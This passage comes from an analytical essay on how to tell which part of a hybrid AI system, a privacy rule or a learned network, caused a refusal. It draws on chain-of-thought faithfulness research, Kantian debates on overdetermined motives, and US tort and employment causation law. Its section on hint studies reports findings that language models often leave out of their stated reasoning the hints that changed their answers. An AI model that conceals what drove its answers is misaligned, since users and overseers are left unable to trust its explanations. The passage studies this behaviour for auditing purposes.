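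The reason the assistant cites distinguishes the vote, the guard and the filter only because it works like a log entry that the user can read. If the assistant always printed the rule's name when the rule fired, this row would no longer distinguish them.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested whether a written policy or a model's training prevails when the two conflict. Two small open models first classified 500 health claims and 500 social media posts as "remove" or "allow", with no policy in the prompt. The researchers then added a policy that was more permissive or more restrictive than the model's default, and counted how many of the verdicts that conflicted with it changed. For Llama-3.1-8B on health claims, the permissive policy changed 69.4 percent of these verdicts, and the restrictive policy only 10.2 percent. The researchers conclude that some models are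 much easier to make more permissive than more restrictive.

But many of these cases may not have been disagreements. For each model and topic, the two sets of conflicts add up to 100 percent of the examples, so one set seems to be everything the model removed by default and the other everything it allowed. The restrictive health policy still allows claims with mainstream support, so it probably also allows many of the claims the model had allowed.

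A test on a fine-tuned model supports the same conclusion. The restrictive policy on hate speech changed 75.0 percent of the verdicts on hateful posts and 79.2 percent on offensive ones, but only 5.1 percent on posts that were neither, which the policy gives no reason to remove. An auditor should therefore record R and L separately for each request rather than infer a conflict from the network's default answer.

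Even a clean set of disagreements shows only which part controls verdicts in general. Whether the assistant uses a vote, a guard or a filter, it refuses all 30 requests for health information that the network would have let through. But these designs differ in which part produces the refusal when both parts would reject a request. The 30 requests may also be unusual, perhaps because they mention health only indirectly, so the network may process them differently from a plain request for a diagnosis.

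### Hint studies and the answers they leave out

Researchers who study whether language models state their real reasons usually select cases in a similar way. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. The hint corresponds to an added rule, and the answer without it to the learned judgment.

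Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, write out which cases count in this kind of test. Let h be the hinted answer, a_u the model's answer without the hint and a_h its answer with the hint. The test scores only the cases where

a_u ≠ h and a_h = h

The test is designed to exclude cases of agreement, in which the model would have given the hinted answer even without the hint (a_u = h).

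The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The study added six types of hints to multiple-choice questions, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that the study considers only cases where a hint influenced the answer. The study's figures are evidence that models conceal influences that changed their answers, but they don't show how models explain answers that had two sufficient grounds.

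Several later studies also score only the runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, with six types of hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The models switched in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with hints, or about 29 percent. In those runs, they acknowledged the hint 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgment is judged, since a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent on the same cases.

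*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also scores only answers that a hint influenced, 10,506 in total. In 55.4 percent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. The reverse happened in only 0.5 percent.

Other designs prevent the hint from agreeing with the model's own answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) choose each hint from the options the model did not pick by itself. *CRoS* (2026) uses questions that the model answers correctly without help, and its hints point only to wrong answers.

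This selection makes sense because when a model abandons its own answer for the hinted one, researchers can be fairly confident that the hint made the difference and that an explanation that doesn't mention it is incomplete. When the answers agree, they can't tell whether such an explanation omits an influence or correctly ignores a hint that had no effect. But an auditor can't apply the results to the diagnosis, where the rule and the network agreed.

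Studies that give models correct hints include cases where the hint agrees with the answer the model would have reached alone, but they don't usually separate those cases out. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave models math problems along with an answer supposedly from a professor. On AIME competition problems, a correct answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 18 to 48 percent, but the model acknowledged the hint only 4 percent of the time, which is good evidence that it relied on the hint without saying so. On the easier MATH-500 set, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 92 percent of the time without help and 97 percent with a correct hint, which it acknowledged 2 percent of the time. In most of those cases the model would probably have given the same answer anyway, so its failure to mention the hint is much weaker evidence that it hid an influence.

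### A test that includes agreement

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, test whether a user's suggested answer influenced a model that gave the same answer. They give the model a question with the suggestion and ask it to finish by naming any information its answer depends on. If the model gives the suggested answer, they ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They label the suggestion influential if at most one of the four answers matches it, and non-influential if at least three do. They leave out cases where exactly two match.

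Nine of eleven frontier models credited only 1 to 31 percent of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent of influential suggestions, but also 65 percent of non-influential ones. Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on examples with the correct label. On answers that agreed with the suggestion, one model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, and chance is 0.5.

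This improves on the earlier studies, but the labels come from the but-for test. If the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion, the response labeled correct is that it relied on nothing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, so their "non-influential" label doesn't rule out internal reliance. In 48 of the 50 false attributions they examined from the trained model, it had credited information it didn't need. Some of those attributions could accurately report a second sufficient ground.

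This scoring marks an assistant wrong for citing the privacy rule as its reason for withholding the diagnosis whenever the network would have refused without the rule. That seems right if the rule was a guard that never acted, but not if there was a vote in which the rule's objection reached the arbiter and was enough for a refusal. The scoring can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the removal test.

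Cheah and colleagues reward a model for mentioning a factor if and only if adding that factor changed its answer. This training raised their main measure, the correlation between a factor's influence and its mention, from near zero to as high as 0.66. But it could make explanations worse when a moral rule and learned judgment agree. If the verdict is overdetermined, adding the rule doesn't change it, so the model would learn to omit the rule even though the rule is a complete ground for the verdict.

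Definitions of a good explanation can have the same problem. Luo and colleagues call an explanation complete if nothing it leaves out causally affected the answer, and sound if everything it cites did. If the auditor measures those effects by removing one ground at a time, neither the rule nor the learned judgment will appear to affect the refusal. An explanation that cites neither would then count as complete, and one that cites either would count as unsound. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how often explanations cite each concept with the size of that concept's effect, which avoids selecting only changed answers. But if researchers change concepts one at a time, two concepts that are each sufficient for the answer will still appear to have little or no effect.

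Luo and colleagues also propose a way for an auditor to test whether the reason cited in a model's explanation is sufficient for its answer. The auditor removes everything the explanation didn't cite and asks the model again. For example, if the explanation for a refusal cites only the missing consent, the auditor can delete the fact that the request comes from an employer. Another refusal would show that the missing consent is enough without the employer's power over the employee, although it wouldn't show that the model used only that reason the first time.

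A method for explaining verdicts on which a moral rule and learned judgment agree needs testing on cases where the cause is already known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates cases with known causes by editing models. In one example, one model is given the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both then answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good measure of faithfulness should match each explanation to the right model.

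An auditor can do something similar with a hybrid system by building a guard and a filter from the same rule and the same network. Both will refuse the employer's request, but the learned judgment produces the guard's refusal, while the rule produces the filter's. A method that gives the same explanation for both systems can't be detecting which part produced the verdict.

### When a test disturbs the system

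Removing a component can push a hybrid system outside its normal operation, as it can with a neural network. To remove the learned judgment, an auditor should replace the network's answer with "no objection" and leave the network running, especially if the network also writes the assistant's reply.

The auditor must also distinguish a rule check that reports no objection from one that doesn't respond. Engineers may write an arbiter to refuse whenever a check fails to respond. If the auditor switches off the rule by shutting down the whole rule service, the arbiter may refuse for that reason alone. The refusal would look like evidence that the learned judgment was enough to produce it, even though the arbiter never consulted that judgment.

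If the rule is text in a prompt, deleting it also changes the prompt's length and wording. The auditor can instead replace it with an unrelated rule of similar length, such as one about office passwords. If the unrelated rule changes the verdict as often as the deletion does, the missing privacy rule may not explain the change.

When a learned component reads the rule's output, as the agent does in Jahn and colleagues' GRACE design, its agreement with the rule may not be independent. If the agent refuses the employer's request, the auditor can test this by running it again without the rule's output. If it still refuses, it has its own ground for refusing. If it proposes disclosure instead, its earlier agreement came from the rule, so the rule was the system's only ground for the verdict, acting both directly and through the agent.

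The auditor can miss the agent's dependence on the rule by testing with a recorded answer. Suppose the auditor saves the agent's refusal, deletes the rule and feeds the saved refusal to the arbiter. The assistant refuses again, so the learned judgment looks like a second sufficient ground, even though the agent would not have refused without the rule. The auditor therefore has to delete the rule before the agent judges the request.

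Rerunning the agent removes only what it read in this case. If the company also trained the agent on the privacy principle, the auditor still needs to compare it with a network trained without that principle.

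## Acting from duty and inclination together

An auditor can switch off a rule and resend the same request, but nobody can rerun a person's choice without their sense of duty. Moral philosophers have still debated how to judge people who have two motives, one moral and one not, when either would have been enough for them to act. Most of this debate concerns moral worth. An action has moral worth if the person deserves praise for doing the right thing, which requires more than the action being right.

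### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers, even children. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but only because honesty is good for business when there is competition. Kant therefore denies that the honest dealing has moral worth. Simmons (1989) points out in *Kant on Moral Worth* that the same motive might lead the shopkeeper to cheat customers after cornering the market.

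Kant thinks it is harder to judge people who enjoy doing what duty requires. His example is a man who helps others because their happiness pleases him. Kant says this help deserves encouragement but has no moral worth. Grief then takes away the man's sympathy, but he still helps, purely from duty, and Kant says his action now has moral worth for the first time.

Neither example involves somebody with both motives, so Simmons adds one that does. In it, the shopkeeper wants to deal fairly because it is a duty, and also knows that cheating would be bad for business. Either motive alone would be enough to make the shopkeeper deal fairly. The question is whether the shopkeeper acts from duty.

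Kant's view looks absurd if it implies that a supporting inclination removes an act's moral worth. The poet Friedrich Schiller mocked the view in a verse about a man who enjoys serving his friends and worries that he therefore isn't virtuous. He is told to try to despise them and then do his duty with aversion.

### Henson's two models

In 1979, Richard Henson argued that Kant had two different ideas of moral worth, as Banham (2011) explains in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*. On the "fitness report" model, saying that an action had moral worth means that the person was in good moral condition at the time. Respect for duty had to be present and strong enough to produce the action by itself, but other motives could be present too. On the "battle citation" model, moral worth is more like a medal for winning a fight against temptation, so duty had to produce the action without help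 from other motives. The action of the shopkeeper with two sufficient motives therefore has moral worth on the first model but not on the second.

Henson finds the battle citation in the *Groundwork*, based on the example of the grieving man, and the fitness report in Kant's later *Doctrine of Virtue*. He thinks the two works are inconsistent because Kant paid too little attention to overdetermined actions.

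The distinction also gives Henson a reply to Schiller, whose joke works only if Kant believed both that a supporting inclination removes moral worth and that acting without moral worth is a moral failing. According to Henson, Kant held only one of these beliefs in each book. In the *Groundwork*, inclination removes moral worth, but nobody has a duty to get into situations that call for a struggle against inclination. Someone who never faces that struggle has done nothing wrong, like a soldier who wins no medal because there was no fighting. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, some duties require a person to adopt a certain goal, so someone who lacks the goal fails in the duty, but enjoying the work does not remove moral worth.

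This defends Kant well against the charge that he wanted people to hate their friends, but it doesn't settle which model is right about the shopkeeper.

### Herman's objection

Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that people can get credit for good luck under the fitness report, because a motive strong enough to produce an action on its own may be too weak when another motive opposes it.

Suppose the shopkeeper deals fairly whenever the total push toward honesty is above 3. Duty always pushes toward honesty with a strength of 5, and profit pushes either toward honesty or against it with a strength of 4.

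| Profit | Total push toward honesty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Favors honesty (what happened) | 5 + 4 = 9 | deals fairly |
| Plays no part | 5 | deals fairly |
| Favors cheating | 5 − 4 = 1 | cheats |

The shopkeeper passes the fitness-report test because duty is enough to ensure honesty when profit plays no part. But with the same sense of duty and the same interest in money, the shopkeeper would cheat if cheating were profitable.

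If Henson required duty to be strong enough to win even when profit opposes it, the two models would become almost the same, as Banham's *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011) explains. Both would require duty to be strong enough to win such a conflict, and they would differ only in whether the conflict took place. The stricter requirement also seems to confuse the worth of one action with virtue, which belongs to a person's character.

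Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*, draws two conditions from Herman's argument. First, the person's concern for duty must lead to the right action, and not by accident. Second, the action must keep its worth even if the person would have failed in other circumstances. The original fitness report violates the first condition, and the stricter version violates the second.

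Herman herself proposes that duty must be the motive on which the person acted. She distinguishes motives from incentives, which are anything that attracts a person toward an action. An incentive becomes a motive only if the person treats it as a reason and includes it in their maxim, the principle on which they act. The shopkeeper may know that honesty pays, and even be pleased about it, without being honest for that reason. If duty is the motive, the action has moral worth even though inclination also supports it. Herman therefore permits overdetermination "with respect to incentives, not motives".

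Duty can also limit an action without motivating it. If an action is permitted but not required, such as holding a sale, the shopkeeper can do it for profit and still be committed to calling it off if it turns out to be wrong. Herman calls duty a limiting condition in such cases, meaning that it restricts what the shopkeeper will do from other motives.

Nicol objects that Herman has solved an easier problem than the original. Suppose the shopkeeper treats both duty and kindness toward customers as reasons for honesty. On Herman's view, including the nonmoral motive in the maxim disqualifies the action from having moral worth. A greedy shopkeeper who is honest purely from duty would then deserve praise, while a kind one who acts on both reasons would not, which is close to the view Schiller mocked.

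Simmons denies that Kant would accept two such reasons as equals. In a later book on religion, Kant argues that nobody can fully adopt both the moral law and self-love, because one has to give way when they conflict. One shopkeeper's maxim might be "I shall always be honest", and another's "I shall always act honestly, except when the profit motive says not to". Both are moved by duty and profit, and both charge the child a fair price, but they differ in which motive would give way in a conflict.

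Simmons also criticizes Henson and Herman for treating duty as a pull that can be stronger or weaker than others. On his reading, a person either has adopted the honest maxim or hasn't. This avoids the arithmetic in the table, but the requirement is severe. Someone has the maxim only if they would have been honest on that occasion whatever the external circumstances, excluding extremes such as torture. If the shopkeeper later abandons the maxim and cheats, the earlier honesty keeps its worth.

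Simmons usefully separates the worth of an action from the worth of a person. Suppose a parent feeds a child out of love but would do it from duty if the love failed. According to Simmons, the parent has moral worth, but the action, which came from love, has none. So a person's readiness to act from duty does not show that duty produced the action.

### Can someone have two motives and act on one?

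Ferguson (2012), in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, reports that Noa Latham can make no sense of the idea that a person can have several motives for an action and be moved by only one of them. Latham therefore concludes that we must take Kant literally, as holding that an action has moral worth only if duty was the person's sole motive.

Herman can reply that the shopkeeper's interest in profit was an incentive and not a motive. But if the shopkeeper knew that honesty was profitable and cared about profit, Herman still has to explain what makes it true that profit wasn't one of the shopkeeper's reasons. The price was the same either way, and people are often poor judges of their own reasons.

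Ferguson argues that the answer depends on Kant's theory of freedom. On Ferguson's account, if motives always operate as causes (the "always causal" framework), Herman's proposal fails, and so does her criticism of Henson's test of sufficiency. But Latham's conclusion doesn't follow either, because Ferguson offers a criterion for telling when duty determined an action even though other motives were present. Ferguson seems right to locate the disagreement in the theory of freedom, because whether a motive can be present without causing the action depends on how motives work, and we can't settle that with examples of honest shopkeepers.

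### Motives that would hold up

Some philosophers reject Kant's assumption that only duty gives an action moral worth. Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold that people deserve praise when they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. Huck does not act from duty, but he responds to Jim's humanity, and that seems enough for praise.

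In 2022, Fearnley asked what this view implies about mixed motives and argued that only some overdetermined actions have moral worth. A politician might volunteer at a food bank both to relieve suffering and to advance a career, when either motive would have been enough. Fearnley rejects the view that one good motive always justifies praise, which would mean the politician deserves it even if a hostile news story would have kept them at home. Fearnley also rejects the view that one self-interested motive always rules out praise, since people who help a friend move house both because they promised and because they enjoy it would then deserve none.

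On this proposal, to deserve praise a person must do the right thing for the right reasons, and must be disposed to do so in a range of other normal situations. Beyond that threshold, the more such situations they would act well in, the more praise they deserve. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. Hostile coverage of a politician is normal in both senses, since journalists often criticize politicians and are supposed to scrutinize them. If the politician's concern for hungry people is so weak that they would stay at home in many situations like this, they deserve no praise for volunteering.

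Fearnley uses normal situations instead of merely similar ones because a small change can make the right action much harder. For example, Aisha runs a marathon for charity, but she would not have run if she had tripped at the start and broken her ankle. That situation differs from the real one only by a small accident, but it is irrelevant to how much praise she deserves.

Fearnley also measures praise by the number of situations in which a person would still act the same way, rather than by the strength of their desire. Suppose Kirke and Lola each donate a £500 bonus. On an invented scale, Kirke's desire to help scores 50 and his wish to keep the money scores 49. Lola's desire to help scores 40, but she isn't tempted to keep the money at all. If strength determined praise, Kirke would deserve more, which Fearnley finds implausible. It matters more whether each would still donate when hungry,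 irritable or unable to remember a banking password. Fearnley doesn't say how many situations are enough, only that there must be enough to rule out luck.

In *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, Jessica Isserow (2018) had already questioned such requirements. She imagines a dog owner who dives into dangerous rapids to save a pet poodle. A critic might say that the rescue deserves no praise because the owner wouldn't have jumped in for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane. That seems irrelevant, even if the owner wouldn't have. But it does seem to matter if the owner wouldn't have jumped in without an audience. Isserow's explanation is that what the owner would have done in other circumstances is only evidence of the actual motive, and the need for an audience reveals that this motive was to win admiration.

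Isserow therefore requires nothing of the person in other situations. The person must care about the rightness of the action, or about what makes it right, for its own sake. They must also bring the action about competently, which means having justified beliefs about it. Cara, who wants to do her duty but flips a coin to find out whether she should donate to famine relief, doesn't qualify even if the coin gives the right answer. But children and people with weak characters can qualify, and Isserow thinks a demand for robustness would wrongly exclude many of them.

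Another of Isserow's examples concerns parents who make great sacrifices for their children but might also wrong other people for the children's sake. Fearnley replies convincingly that what matters is whether the parents would make the same rightful sacrifice in other normal situations, and they probably would. The reply doesn't work for someone who is usually selfish but on one occasion helps a stranger out of real concern. Fearnley may not be able to praise that person, as Isserow can.

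Isserow seems right that a counterfactual is often only evidence of a motive, but in the politician's case that evidence is ambiguous. A politician who stays home after a hostile story may never have cared about hungry people, or may have cared too little to endure bad publicity. Isserow explicitly leaves aside actions with both admirable and less admirable motives, so Fearnley gives the more complete answer to the shopkeeper problem.

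### Frankfurt's intervener

A parallel debate concerns responsibility, which covers blame as well as praise. Many philosophers have accepted that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, calls this the principle of alternate possibilities and argues that it is false.

Frankfurt starts with a man called Jones, who decides to do something and is then threatened with terrible suffering unless he does it. Jones might be so stubborn that threats never affect him, or so frightened that he forgets his decision and acts only from fear. Frankfurt is most interested in a reasonable Jones who would have given in to the threat but in fact acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt holds this Jones fully responsible because the threat played no part in what he did.

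This example also bears on Latham's challenge, because it describes a person who has two sufficient grounds and acts on only one of them. Latham could answer that the threat never became one of Jones's motives. Frankfurt concedes that it would be very hard to know whether such a person acted on the decision, the threat or both.

One can also object that Jones could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not interfere. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will force Jones to choose that action, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just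 as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place.

A common reply is that Jones still had a small alternative, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as the facial twitch in Frankfurt's own illustration, and Jones might have given a different sign. But it is hard to see how the possibility of a different twitch could make Jones responsible for the action.

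Robert Kane, Carl Ginet and David Widerker raised a more difficult problem. If the sign guarantees the decision, something before the decision determined it, and incompatibilists, who think responsibility is incompatible with determinism, will deny that Jones was responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after giving it. So the example may not persuade incompatibilists, but it still strongly supports the narrower point that a backup that never acts doesn't reduce a person's responsibility.

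Frankfurt ends with a revised principle that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. Because of the word "only", the principle does not excuse someone who acts partly because there was no alternative and partly because they really wanted to. Frankfurt thinks such a person may well be responsible.

Black is in the same causal position as an idle guard in a hybrid system. He acts only if Jones is about to choose wrongly, just as the guard acts only if the learned component proposes disclosure. In both cases the outcome is certain, but the backup does nothing to produce it.

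### What the views would require of a cited rule

Suppose the workplace assistant refuses to disclose the diagnosis and cites its privacy rule. The table translates each view as closely as possible.

| View | Requirement for a person | Closest requirement for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness report | duty was present and enough by itself | the rule fired and was enough by itself |
| Battle citation, and Latham's reading | duty acted without help | only the rule objected |
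| Herman | duty was the motive acted on | the arbiter acted on the rule's answer and no other |
| Fearnley | the right reasons would also prevail in other normal situations | the rule would also prevent disclosure in other ordinary requests |
| Isserow | the person cared about what matters and had justified beliefs | none |
| Frankfurt | the person's own decision led to the action | the rule's objection led to the refusal |

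The fitness report is too lenient for this purpose, because even a guard that never acted would pass. The battle citation is too strict, because it would allow the assistant to cite the rule only for the 30 requests in 1,000 that the network would have let through. Herman's requirement fits better. The rule meets it in a fixed-priority system and in a filter that refuses as soon as the rule fires, but not as an idle guard. The rule also fails it in a parallel vote, where the arbiter uses both answers, for the reason that troubled Nicol.

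Herman's objection to the fitness report also applies to a weighted sum in which support for disclosure subtracts from the total. The rule can then be enough for a refusal when the network contributes nothing, but not when the network's output supports disclosure. An engineer who tests the rule only in the first case would miss this. Fearnley's requirement suggests other tests, such as rewording the request. A rule triggered by the word "diagnosis" might not apply when the employer asks what is wrong with the employee.

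The comparison fails in other respects because a rule layer has no motives. It doesn't have to overcome a temptation to disclose the diagnosis, and it can't care about the employee's privacy. Herman says a person acted on a motive when the person treated something as a reason, whereas an engineer who says that an arbiter acted on the rule's answer means only that the code used that value. The rule can therefore cause the refusal without deserving moral credit.

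The learned judgment also differs from the shopkeeper's interest in profit because it may respond to the harm that disclosure would do, which is a moral consideration. Its agreement with the rule therefore needn't detract from the refusal's moral worth. A closer human parallel is someone who keeps a secret both because it is right and because telling it would hurt a friend. Isserow's account allows for both concerns.

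The people at the company who installed the rule may have wanted to protect employees, to avoid a fine, or both. We can ask the same questions about their motives that philosophers ask about the shopkeeper's. Courts also ask these questions when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful motive for dismissing someone.

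## How courts treat decisions with two sufficient grounds

Someone who sues over an injury normally has to prove that it would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. When two causes were each sufficient to produce the injury, that requirement would leave the injured person with nobody to sue, so courts have made exceptions. The exceptions differ for a burned house, a dismissed teacher and a government agency's order, because the law has a different purpose in each case.

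### Two fires

*COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn, 2022) describes the standard American case, *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920). Sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire alone would have done all the damage, so the railway was not a but-for cause, but the court still treated it as a cause.

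The American Law Institute, whose "Restatements" summarize the common law, adopted the same approach. Section 27 of its Restatement Third of Torts treats each of several acts as a factual cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time. Because of the words "at the same time", the exception covers only overdetermination. A fire that arrives after another fire has burned down the house is a preempted backup, and whoever lit it is not liable for the house.

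*Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (Justice Owen, 1927) concerned a similar pair of fires in Wisconsin. The fires joined 940 feet north of the plaintiff's property, and the jury found that each was a proximate cause of its destruction. The court accepted both findings. It also held that the railroad had to prove the other fire had a natural origin, if that was a defense at all.

Lawyers still disagree about whether a defendant should be liable when another sufficient cause of the harm involved no wrongdoing. When Kohn wrote, the Institute was debating whether to bar recovery in such cases. Supporters of the change thought it unfair to hold a defendant liable for harm that would have happened without any wrongdoing. Kohn replies with a hypothetical lunch at which Ellen, who has asthma, catches COVID-19 and later dies. Both of her companions were infected, and exposure to either was probably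 enough. One didn't know about the infection, while the other knew and came anyway. Under the proposed change, the companion who knew would escape liability because the other was also there.

In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) distinguish causation from a "no worse off" limit on legal responsibility, which applies when the injury would almost certainly have occurred anyway through something for which nobody is responsible. Lawyers often confuse this limit with the but-for test. If causation and the limit are kept separate, one can accept that the railway's fire burned the house and still argue about whether the railway should pay if lightning started the other fire.

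Sebok writes in *Damages* that if both causes are wrongful, a later part of the Restatement makes both wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damages. If two fires destroy a house, dividing the damages between the wrongdoers doesn't imply that each fire burned half of it.

### The driver who did not brake

A harder tort case involves two failures to act. A rental company lets out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hits a pedestrian without ever pressing the brake pedal. Let B be 1 if the brakes are defective, D be 1 if the driver doesn't press the pedal, and H be 1 if the car hits the pedestrian:

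H = B OR D

This has the same form as the parallel vote, so it treats the company and the driver alike. To show that one preempted the other, a lawyer needs another variable to hold fixed, like the guard's G. Suppose F is 1 if the brakes fail when the driver presses the pedal:

F = B AND NOT D

H = D OR F

The driver never pressed the pedal, so F is 0. If we hold F at 0 and change D to 0, the car stops. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the driver is now a cause and the company is not. The equations are the same as the guard's, with the driver's inaction replacing the learned judgment and the defective brakes replacing the rule.

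But the guard's variable G describes whether a piece of code acted, while F relies on the odd claim that defective brakes haven't failed until somebody tries them. It's also hard to see how the driver's inaction led to the collision except through the brakes not operating. The model with F therefore only weakly supports blaming the driver alone.

Other changes to the model depend on facts that a court can investigate, so each side can use the model to work out which facts to look for, although it doesn't decide the case. If the driver had room to swerve, the driver could have prevented the collision even with bad brakes, while the company could not have prevented it by repairing them. The driver alone would then be a cause under the 2015 definition. If the driver didn't brake because they had noticed the defect, the model would need an arrow from the company's neglect to the driver's.

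Richard Wright, who devised the NESS test, has changed his mind about the answer. He once gave priority to the driver, because pressing the pedal is the first step in braking. In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case* (2025), he gives it to the defect, arguing that it had already made braking impossible and that nobody can cause the failure of a process that has already failed. Neither argument seems decisive. The defect existed first, and the driver's omission came at an earlier step in braking, but it isn't clear why either kind of priority should prevent the other failure from counting as a cause.

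Wright acknowledges that he and others misdescribed *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928) as a case in which the brakes were defective and the company escaped liability because the injury would have happened anyway. He now says the court found too little evidence of a defect. Justice Sayre's opinion is narrower than that. Sayre describes the evidence about the brakes as conflicting and sends the case back because the trial judge had refused to give the jury two instructions that the company requested. He approves those instructions without quoting them, so the opinion doesn't establish how the court would have treated defective brakes that the driver never used.

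Wright compares *Saunders* with a 2025 Florida verdict that held both Tesla and a driver liable for a fatal crash. The driver had bent down to find a dropped phone, and the car's design let him override automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. In Wright's analysis, the crash would not have happened if the driver had paid attention and braked, or if the car had stopped itself, so each failure was a but-for cause. The crash required both safeguards to fail, whereas in the hypothetical version of *Saunders* either failure alone was enough.

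A parallel-vote assistant that wrongly discloses a diagnosis is like the Florida car, because a disclosure, unlike a refusal, depends on both parts.

### Two motives for one decision

Employment cases raise the same problem when a single decision maker has two reasons for a decision. Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, had argued with cafeteria staff and made an obscene gesture at two students. He had also called a radio station and told it about a memo on teachers' dress. The school board declined to renew his contract, citing the gesture and the call. The trial court found that the Constitution protected the call and that the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision, so it ordered the board to reinstate him.

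Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*, Justice Rehnquist (1977) rejected that reasoning. Doyle had to prove that the protected call was a motivating factor. The board could then defend itself by proving, on a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that it would have made the same decision without the call. Otherwise, Rehnquist argued, speaking could leave a marginal employee better off than staying silent. The board eventually won the case.

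The Court called this a test of causation, but its reasoning resembles the "no worse off" limit. The Court reasoned that even if the call influenced the board, Doyle should not get his job back if he would have lost it anyway because of the gesture and his other conduct.

The main issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) was the influence of sex stereotypes on a partnership decision. Ann Hopkins had helped win a $25 million contract for her accounting firm and was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership that year. The firm put her candidacy on hold. The trial judge found that the firm's complaints about how she treated staff were genuine, but that sex stereotypes had also affected the decision. One partner suggested "a course at charm school", and another advised her to wear makeup and jewelry.

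Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids decisions made "because of" sex. Four of the nine Supreme Court justices said these words don't require but-for causation. They gave the example of two forces that move an object, either of which would have moved it alone. If only but-for causes counted, neither force would have caused the movement, and the justices wrote that "This cannot be so." They therefore asked whether sex was a factor at the moment of the decision. They found it "perfectly consistent" to say that sex was a factor and that the decision would have been the same without it.

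This part of the opinion didn't have a majority. Justice O'Connor agreed that the firm should have to prove that it would have made the same decision, but thought that "because of" did mean but-for causation. The case is therefore stronger authority on the burden of proof than on the meaning of "cause".

The four justices also required an employer to prove that a lawful reason had motivated it at the time and was strong enough to produce the decision alone. Showing that the reason would have *justified* the decision was not enough, because the employer might not have acted on it. Price Waterhouse failed to prove this when the case went back to the trial judge, who ordered the firm to make Hopkins a partner.

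Congress changed the consequences of such proof in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, partly, the Act states, to respond to recent Supreme Court decisions. *Revised Enforcement Guidance on Recent Developments in Disparate Treatment Theory*, from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, quotes the provision under which an employee establishes discrimination by showing that a protected trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer. Proof that the employer would have made the same decision without considering the trait no longer defeats the claim, but it limits the remedy. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit quotes the remedies that remain, which include a declaration that the employer broke the law, some injunctions and attorney's fees. The court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire, reinstate or promote the employee.

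Congress did not extend this rule to every employment claim. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee who alleges age discrimination must prove that age was a but-for cause. The burden of proof never shifts to the employer, even if the employee shows that age was one motive. In 2013, the Court also required but-for causation for claims that an employer retaliated against someone for complaining of discrimination. The dissenting justices objected that this applied different causation standards to two protections in the same law. An employee whose sex and earlier complaint both motivated a dismissal could win the sex discrimination claim and lose the retaliation claim, even though a third, lawful reason was sufficient for the dismissal in both.

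In *Bostock* (2020), the Court emphasized that an event can have several but-for causes. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men can't escape liability by pointing out that his attraction to men was a cause as well as his sex. This helps an employee only when the decision needed both factors. If either was enough, neither is a but-for cause, but the employee can still use the motivating-factor rule from 1991, which *Bostock* left in place.

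| Claim | Employee must prove | Employer can then prove | If a lawful ground was also sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public employee's speech (1977) | speech was a motivating factor | same decision | employer avoids liability |
| Sex discrimination (1989) | sex was a motivating factor | same decision | employer avoids liability |
| Discrimination under the 1991 law | a protected trait was a motivating factor | same decision | employer is liable, but remedies are limited |
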